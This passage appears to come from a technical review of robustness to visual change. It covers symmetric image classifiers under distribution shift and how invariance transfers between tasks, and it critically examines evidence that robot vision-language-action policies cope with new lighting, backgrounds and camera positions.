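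The symmetry of the images did not predict how much a model gained from built-in symmetry. The gain was largest for aircraft, at 27.9 points, and only 1.8 points for tissue slides. A transformer with the same built-in symmetry also beat its ordinary counterpart on all nine datasets. Its average gain was 10.5 points, but it gained only 2.6 on aircraft.

### Gains already present before the shift

Hölzl and colleagues also tested the networks on pictures from other sources. They trained the networks on Oxford Pets and tested them on Tsinghua Dogs, whose photos were taken in different places with different cameras, with 501 exact duplicates between the two sets removed. ConvNeXt-C4 led by 15.26 points. Its lead was 2.25 points on tissue slides from other hospitals and 1.49 points on Places365, a second collection of scenes.

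To see whether the symmetry protected the network from the shift, we have to compare these leads with the ones that ConvNeXt-C4 already had on validation pictures from the original sources:

| Training set and shifted test set | Lead on familiar pictures | Lead on shifted pictures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets to Tsinghua Dogs | 15.22 | 15.26 | +0.04 |
| PCam tissue slides to Camelyon17 | 1.84 | 2.25 | +0.41 |
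| SUN397 scenes to Places365 | 2.74 | 1.49 | −1.25 |

Almost all of the lead on dogs existed before the shift. On tissue slides, the lead grew by no more than the original lead's sampling error of about 0.4 points, with three runs per network. On scenes, the lead fell by nearly half.

Hölzl and colleagues present these results as evidence that ConvNeXt-C4 learned something general and did not just memorise its training set. This is fair, since most of its gains survived. But the results don't show that equivariance gives any extra protection against a natural shift. The paper reports leads rather than accuracies on the shifted pictures, so one can't calculate effective robustness. A 15-point lead may also be harder to keep on a more difficult test.

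On ImageNet-V2, the ordinary ConvNeXt led by 4.45 points. Both networks had trained on all of ImageNet, about 1.28 million pictures, well past the point where the advantage of built-in symmetry should disappear. Extending the fitted line to that many pictures would give ConvNeXt a lead of about 6.6 points on familiar pictures. Its lead on ImageNet-V2 therefore looks more like an effect of plentiful data than a special weakness of the network with built-in symmetry under shift.

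### Learned invariances and new tasks

Developers often train a network on one task and reuse its features for another, so an invariance that suits the first task may not suit the second. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* tests this with artificial pictures that the experimenters control completely. Each picture shows one of 61 objects on a landscape, altered by some combination of 18 transformations, such as rotation, blur or a change of hue.

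The experimenters trained pairs of networks on pictures of 30 objects. One network in each pair trained on pictures with the same three alterations as a later task, and the other trained on pictures with three different ones. The experimenters then froze the features and trained only a new output layer on the later task. Both networks had done about equally well on their original task, but the one with matching alterations did much better on the later one. This difference was usually larger than the effect of changing the architecture or varying the number of training pictures from 1,000 to 500,000.

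In these tests, extra invariances did no harm unless they conflicted with the new task, but performance fell quickly when a needed invariance was missing. This supports broad augmentation when the developer doesn't know what changes to expect. The effect was smaller on CIFAR, where the number of training images mattered at least as much. Retraining the whole network with more data for the new task also reduced the advantage of matching alterations.

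The learned invariance also weakened on real photographs. The experimenters measured how far an alteration moved a network's features, relative to the distance between two random pictures. On the artificial pictures, this ratio was 0.14 for alterations that the network had trained on and 0.39 for networks trained without alterations. On the real photographs in CIFAR-10, the ratios were 0.37 and 0.44. Some of the effect remained, but a developer can't assume that a network trained to ignore blur in one kind of picture will ignore it as well in another.

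A network can also learn a harmful invariance without anyone intending it. In another experiment, researchers pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a network to recognise the photographs. The objects were irrelevant to this task, and the network learned to ignore them. Its accuracy on photographs with pasted objects was 97%, compared with 89% for a network trained on clean photographs. But when the researchers reused its features to recognise the ten objects, accuracy was only 15%, where guessing would give 10% and the features of the network trained on clean photographs gave 56%.

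### When an invariance removes the answer

An invariant classifier gives a picture and all its altered versions the same answer. If some of those versions have different correct labels, it must get some of them wrong, however long it trains. Call a picture and its altered versions an orbit, $O$. The highest accuracy that any invariant classifier can reach is

$$\mathbb E_O\Big[\max_y P(Y=y \mid O)\Big],$$

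because the best it can do is choose the most common label in each orbit.

Handwritten sixes and nines, an example that Bouyahia and colleagues also use, show how much accuracy a model can lose this way. Suppose every 9 is an exact upside-down 6 and all ten digits are equally common. A fifth of the pictures are then sixes and nines, and a classifier that gives the same answer when a picture is turned upside down can get at most half of those right. Its accuracy can't exceed 90%, even if it gets all the other digits right.

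Scene recognition probably has a weaker version of this problem, since knowing that the sky is at the top helps a model recognise a beach. When Hölzl and colleagues removed the orientation information from ConvNeXt-C4, its accuracy on SUN397 fell from 38.5% to 27.7%, well below the ordinary ConvNeXt's 35.8%. On tissue slides, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

Colour in medical images is harder to handle because some colour differences are irrelevant to the diagnosis and others inform it. Hospitals stain tissue differently, so a network that tolerates small colour changes may do better at a new hospital. But the stain also distinguishes cell nuclei from the surrounding tissue, and redness can distinguish an inflamed patch of skin from a harmless brown one of the same shape. A network that ignored hue would have a flip rate of zero under any change of hue, but it would give both patches the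 same diagnosis.

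## Robot policies under changed lighting, backgrounds and camera positions

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, controls a robot. It takes in pictures from the robot's cameras and an instruction such as "put the cup on the coaster", and outputs a short series of motor commands. The robot carries out some of these commands, takes new pictures and runs the model again, until it has finished the task or clearly failed. Researchers call any program that turns observations into movements, including a VLA, a "policy".

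A robot policy's output partly determines what its cameras show next, whereas a classifier's answer has no effect on the next picture. Steady output on recorded pictures is therefore weaker evidence of real-world performance for a robot policy than for a classifier. In tests of task completion, most of them in simulation, strong recent policies coped fairly well with new lighting but often badly with a moved camera.

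### The RoboChallenge argument

To start every RoboChallenge run the same way, Yakefu and colleagues have the tester move the objects until the live camera view matches a reference picture laid over it. They deliberately leave drift in lighting and camera positions uncorrected, because they think a good model should cope with it.

In their experience the drift does little harm, and their evidence is the one recorded input that they altered by hand, for which the outputs largely matched. The argument seems to have three steps:

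1. Altering one recorded input barely changed the output.
2. The output would therefore barely change at other moments and in other tasks.
3. The robot would therefore succeed about as often.

The first step is an observation, but the other two need evidence that the test doesn't provide. Each input shows a single moment of one task, and a new background may matter much more just before the arm grasps something than while it crosses an empty table. Yakefu and colleagues do not say how many models they ran or how they judged a match. The alterations they name are background changes and occlusions, so the test may not have covered camera drift, one of their two worries.

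They also did not measure task success under the same changes, which would have tested the third step directly. Their usual ten runs per task would have been too few for this, because if a policy succeeds half the time, the standard error of the difference between two sets of ten runs is about 22 percentage points.

Other results in Yakefu and colleagues' paper suggest that success can depend heavily on details of the scene. With the same objects, task and model, they have seen the success rate go from 0% to 100%, or from 100% to 0%. One tester, who had worked on the model, found places on the table where it was more likely to succeed and kept putting the box there. Moving a box differs from replacing a background, and they present the picture test only as a proof of concept, but the test is still weak evidence for the general claim that the environment hardly affects the results.

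### Small errors in a closed loop

When a policy's outputs affect its later inputs, engineers call the arrangement a closed loop. A simple model shows why this matters. Let $e_t$ be the distance between the gripper and where it should be at step $t$. Suppose that altering the pictures adds an error $\delta$ to every movement, and that a share $\lambda$ of the existing displacement remains after each step. Then

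$$e_{t+1} = \lambda e_t + \delta, \qquad e_n = \delta\,\frac{1-\lambda^n}{1-\lambda},$$

if the gripper starts in the right place. (For $\lambda = 1$, the sum is $n\delta$.)

If a policy makes an error of 1 millimetre per movement and corrects half of any displacement at each step, the gripper ends up about 2 millimetres off. If the policy corrects nothing, the gripper is 5 centimetres off after 50 steps. If the displacement grows by 5% at each step, the gripper is about 21 centimetres off after 50 steps. Comparing outputs on recorded pictures would give the same 1 millimetre in all three cases, because it measures only $\delta$, the error per movement, and not $\lambda$, which describes how the displacement shrinks or grows from step to step. Finding $\lambda$ requires knowing what the policy does when its pictures show the gripper in the wrong place, and a recording of a successful run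 contains few such pictures.

A policy that doesn't use its camera images has $\delta = 0$ under every change to them, so it would pass the output test, like the classifier that always gives the same answer. But it also can't adjust when someone moves the cup.

Researchers have often checked whether a robot policy's error on recorded data predicts its success. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites a study of six versions of policies for a Google robot. Low error on recorded actions had an average correlation of only 0.308 with success on the physical robot, while success in a simulator built to look like the real scene had a correlation of 0.924. *WorldToken* (2026) tested 50 policies in simulation and found that lower error generally went with higher success but did not reliably rank similar versions. *The Great March 100* (2026) found a clear link on physical robots but tested only three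 models.

So action error on recorded data, which compares a policy's output with what a human demonstrator did, can separate good policies from much worse ones. Output matching should be a weaker guide because it only compares the policy with itself.

*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) gives a more direct warning, although it altered the robot arm's readings of its own position, not the images. It tested diffusion policies, which start from random movements and refine them, on a standard simulated task. Each policy had a score, α, measured on recorded data, and those with a low α looked robust to wrong readings. Across 16 policies, those with lower α tended to succeed less often even when the readings were perfect (the rank correlation between α and success was 0.93). A policy that has learned to give its position readings little weight is probably less affected by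 errors in them, but also makes poor use of them when they are accurate.

### Policies that ignore part of their input

In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested ACT, a fairly small policy, in simulation with reworded instructions, random words, no instruction, and instructions for a different task. Its success rate hardly changed in any of these tests. The researchers suspect that ACT ignores the instruction, and the scene was apparently enough to show which task to do. This made ACT look very robust, but a robot has limited use if it does the old task when told to do a new one. When they reworded the instructions for π0.5, a much larger VLA, its success rate on two-armed tasks fell by 64% relative to its original level.

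*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object in simulated scenes, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six vision-language-action models closed it almost only where the requested object had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. The other five models' outputs were stable when they should have changed, and a test that altered only backgrounds would not have revealed this.

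### Lighting, backgrounds and cameras

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and LIBERO-Plus contains about 10,000 altered versions of them. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Future for Action*, list success rates for several VLAs, including π0 and π0.5, the two models that did best in the original RoboChallenge results:

| Model | Unaltered tasks | New lighting | New background | Moved camera |
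|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 93.5% | 92.2% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 94.1% | 85.0% | 81.4% | 13.8% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 8.1% | 34.8% | 0.8% |

The RoboChallenge claim about backgrounds is fairly accurate here for π0.5, less accurate for π0, and would have been badly wrong for the older OpenVLA. Moving the camera hurt π0 and π0.5 much more than changing the lighting or background. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern across six models on LIBERO-Plus, with average success of 95.4% under new lighting and 58.3% with a moved camera. The camera moves in LIBERO-Plus are deliberate and may be much larger than the drift of a mounted camera, so these figures don't show that drift spoiled the RoboChallenge results.

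Camera movement is harder to handle because it can look like movement of the object. A cup appears further to the right in the image both when the camera shifts left and when someone pushes the cup right, but the arm should move differently only in the second case. To respond correctly to both, the policy must be able to work out where the camera is. Lighting changes are much less ambiguous, because a change in brightness rarely means that the arm should move differently.

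There is less evidence from physical robots. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested π0.5 and another policy, LaWAM, on two real-world tasks. Both did well in normal conditions and much worse under most of the visual changes, which included contradictory views from different cameras and another object placed where the target usually stood. The sample is small, but the results are evidence against any general claim that visual disturbances no longer impair VLAs.

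### Invariance co-training

Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, trained policies to be invariant and then measured task success on physical robots. They started with behaviour cloning, in which a policy learns to copy the movements in human demonstrations, and collected 200 demonstrations per task. They added still scenes, each shown from several viewpoints or with different lighting or clutter, which are easy to make because no robot has to move.

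The extra training works on pairs of pictures. Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the features that the network computes from the two pictures. The penalties are

$$L_{\text{same}} = \lVert z_1 - z_2\rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{different}} = \max\big(0,\ 0.5 - \lVert z_1 - z_2\rVert^2\big).$$

The first penalty applies when both pictures show the same situation, and the second when they show different ones. Suppose the squared distance is 0.3. A pair from the same situation then adds 0.3 to the loss, and a pair from different situations adds 0.2. A network that gave every picture the same features would reduce the first penalty to zero, but every pair from different situations would add 0.5 to the loss. To keep the loss low, the network must therefore be stable and also tell situations apart.

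The experiments tested new viewpoints, new lighting and added clutter, with 20 trials per method. The tasks were putting a pen in a cup, opening a tap and using a kitchen rack. Average success was about 40% higher than with behaviour cloning. The paper does not specify whether this is relative or in percentage points, but it is almost certainly in points, because elsewhere the paper reports the average of 0.40 and 0.20 gains in success rate as 30%. Twenty trials give imprecise figures for any single condition, but chance is unlikely to explain an average gain of 40 points.

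The extra pictures alone could have caused part of the gain. The best check of this used DROID, a large public collection of robot recordings. Adding DROID to behaviour cloning in the ordinary way gave a success rate of about 0.20 to 0.30 from new viewpoints. The invariance method, using the same recordings, reached 0.60 on the pen task and 0.70 on putting a book in a container. This is good evidence that the training method matters as well as the data.

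The experiment doesn't show that invariance alone explains the policy's success from new viewpoints. During training, the network also had to locate objects and estimate the distance between two cameras, which it can't do if its features contain no information about the camera. Without these two tasks, the success rate from new viewpoints was 0.25 lower, so they seem to have helped the policy account for the camera's position rather than ignore it. Yang and colleagues report success rates but not how steady the robot's movements became, so the experiment is better evidence for this training method than for using stability to predict performance.

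In simulation, the invariance-trained policy also did better than behaviour cloning. The policy's success rate stayed above 40% even with five added objects, while behaviour cloning's fell from 35% with one added object to 10% with five.

### Stability of the internal state

Gu and colleagues, in their September 2026 study, compared stability and success more directly. They worked with a world action model, which learns to predict how a scene will develop as well as how to move. In their version, all the visual information passes through a compact internal state before it reaches the part that chooses movements. They trained this state to predict the features that a separate, frozen network computes from future pictures, and they tried three such networks as teachers. These are the success rates, all in simulation:

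| Teacher network | Unaltered tasks | New lighting | New background | All LIBERO-Plus changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA2 | 99.2% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 87.3% |
| DINOv2 | 98.2% | 88.2% | 44.3% | 52.8% |
| VGGT | 88.8% | 51.7% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| None | 91.9% | 51.5% | 34.7% | 24.0% |

To measure stability, they rendered the same moment twice, changing either the lighting or the table texture, and measured how far the network's internal state moved. They divided this by the average distance between the states of different scenes, so that a network wouldn't score better just by responding weakly to everything. The V-JEPA2 version's state moved least under both changes, and that version also had the highest success rate under both. The DINOv2 version's state moved further, and it succeeded less often.

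Here, stability indicated a difference between versions that success on unaltered tasks did not. The V-JEPA2 and DINOv2 versions were one point apart on unaltered tasks but 47 points apart with new backgrounds. However, the comparison covers only a few versions of one model, and the teachers differ in many ways besides stability. Gu and colleagues describe the result as an association, not proof of a cause.

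They also added random noise to the internal state and measured how much success fell. With the strongest noise, the V-JEPA2 version lost 6.6 points, the DINOv2 version 14.2 and the VGGT version only 2.5. The VGGT version's success was already low without noise, so it had little room to fall, as with the weaker video models in simulated weather.

### Training on altered appearances

In *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (November 2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues trained 896 policies, most of them diffusion policies, on seven simulated LIBERO tasks. Some policies learned only from the original demonstrations, while others also learned from copies with new textures and lighting, a form of data augmentation. The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether the robot's two cameras have to show the same altered appearance, but the study is also relevant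 to stability.

One test by Jiang and colleagues changed the colour balance by up to 10% and the brightness by up to 15%. Policies trained on altered appearances succeeded in 87.2% of runs without the change and in 86.3% when both cameras showed the same change. Policies without any such training were also hardly affected, going from 86.6% to 86.3%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the test is too mild to show whether the training made policies invariant or they were already insensitive to the change. The RoboChallenge test has a similar weakness, because it did not include a model known to be sensitive to the same alterations.

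In a harder test with textures absent from training, altered training pictures raised average success from 72.6% to 82.9%. The effect varied widely between tasks. Success at putting two cans in a basket rose from 27% to 83%, but success at putting a bowl in a drawer fell from 65% to 51%.

They also measured the stability of the policies' visual features, dividing the change in features caused by a new appearance by the change caused by a new situation. A lower ratio means more stability. For new textures and lighting, training on altered appearances lowered the ratio from 0.216 to 0.036, and average success rose.

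Recolouring the target object during training lowered the ratio for colour from 0.157 to 0.048 when both cameras showed the same colour, a threefold gain in stability. Yet success on colours absent from training was 2.0 points lower than for policies trained only on new textures and lighting. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory analysis, but such a large gain in stability without any gain in success is hard to reconcile with the idea that more stable features mean better performance.

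These policies still depended heavily on their cameras. Blacking out the robot's wrist camera lowered the success rate of policies trained on altered appearances by about 56 points. Showing the target 10 centimetres out of place in that camera's view lowered their success rate by about 33 points on average, and from 82% to 2% on the task with the two cans. Testing only the mild lighting change would have made these policies look very robust.

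### Simulated tests and physical robots

Simulated tests are useful for choosing a policy only if policies rank in roughly the same order on physical robots. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five vision-language-action (VLA) models on nine table-top tasks, in three simulators and on a real arm. Under visual changes (blur, contrast and lighting), the rank correlation between simulated and real success was 0.7 for SIMPLER, 0.6 for REALM and 0.0 for VLA-Arena.

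With only five policies, these correlations are very uncertain. A correlation of 0.6 has a rough 95% interval from −0.6 to 0.97. The published rankings also suggest that a test doesn't need to use the same type of change as the ranking it predicts. REALM's ranking under layout changes has a correlation of 0.8 with the real ranking under visual changes, which is higher than the correlation for REALM's own visual test. The real ranking with unfamiliar objects has a correlation of 0.9 with the real ranking under visual changes. Differences in the policies' general quality may explain most of this agreement, as with the video models in simulated weather.

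The same study gives some support to the RoboChallenge team's experience. On the real arm, visual changes hurt performance less than rewording the instruction, changing the layout or using unfamiliar objects did. But the visual changes did not include moving the camera.

Morgan and colleagues tested one ACT policy in simulation and on a physical arm, using five tasks under seven conditions. Simulated success explained 49% of the variance in real success, probably in part because some tasks are easy or hard in both settings. When they divided each result by the policy's success without changes, simulation and reality differed by an average of 12.3 points. This suggests simulation can roughly predict how much a change will reduce a policy's success. They tested only one policy, so the results don't show whether simulation can identify the most robust of several.

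Ordinary success rates in simulation can already predict well how policies rank in the real world. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), simulated and real success at picking up objects had a rank correlation of 0.98, and in *RoboLab* (2026), four policies ranked in the same order in simulation and in reality. For model selection, a simulated test of changed lighting or camera position is worth running only if it predicts real-world rankings better than ordinary success does, and neither study checks this.
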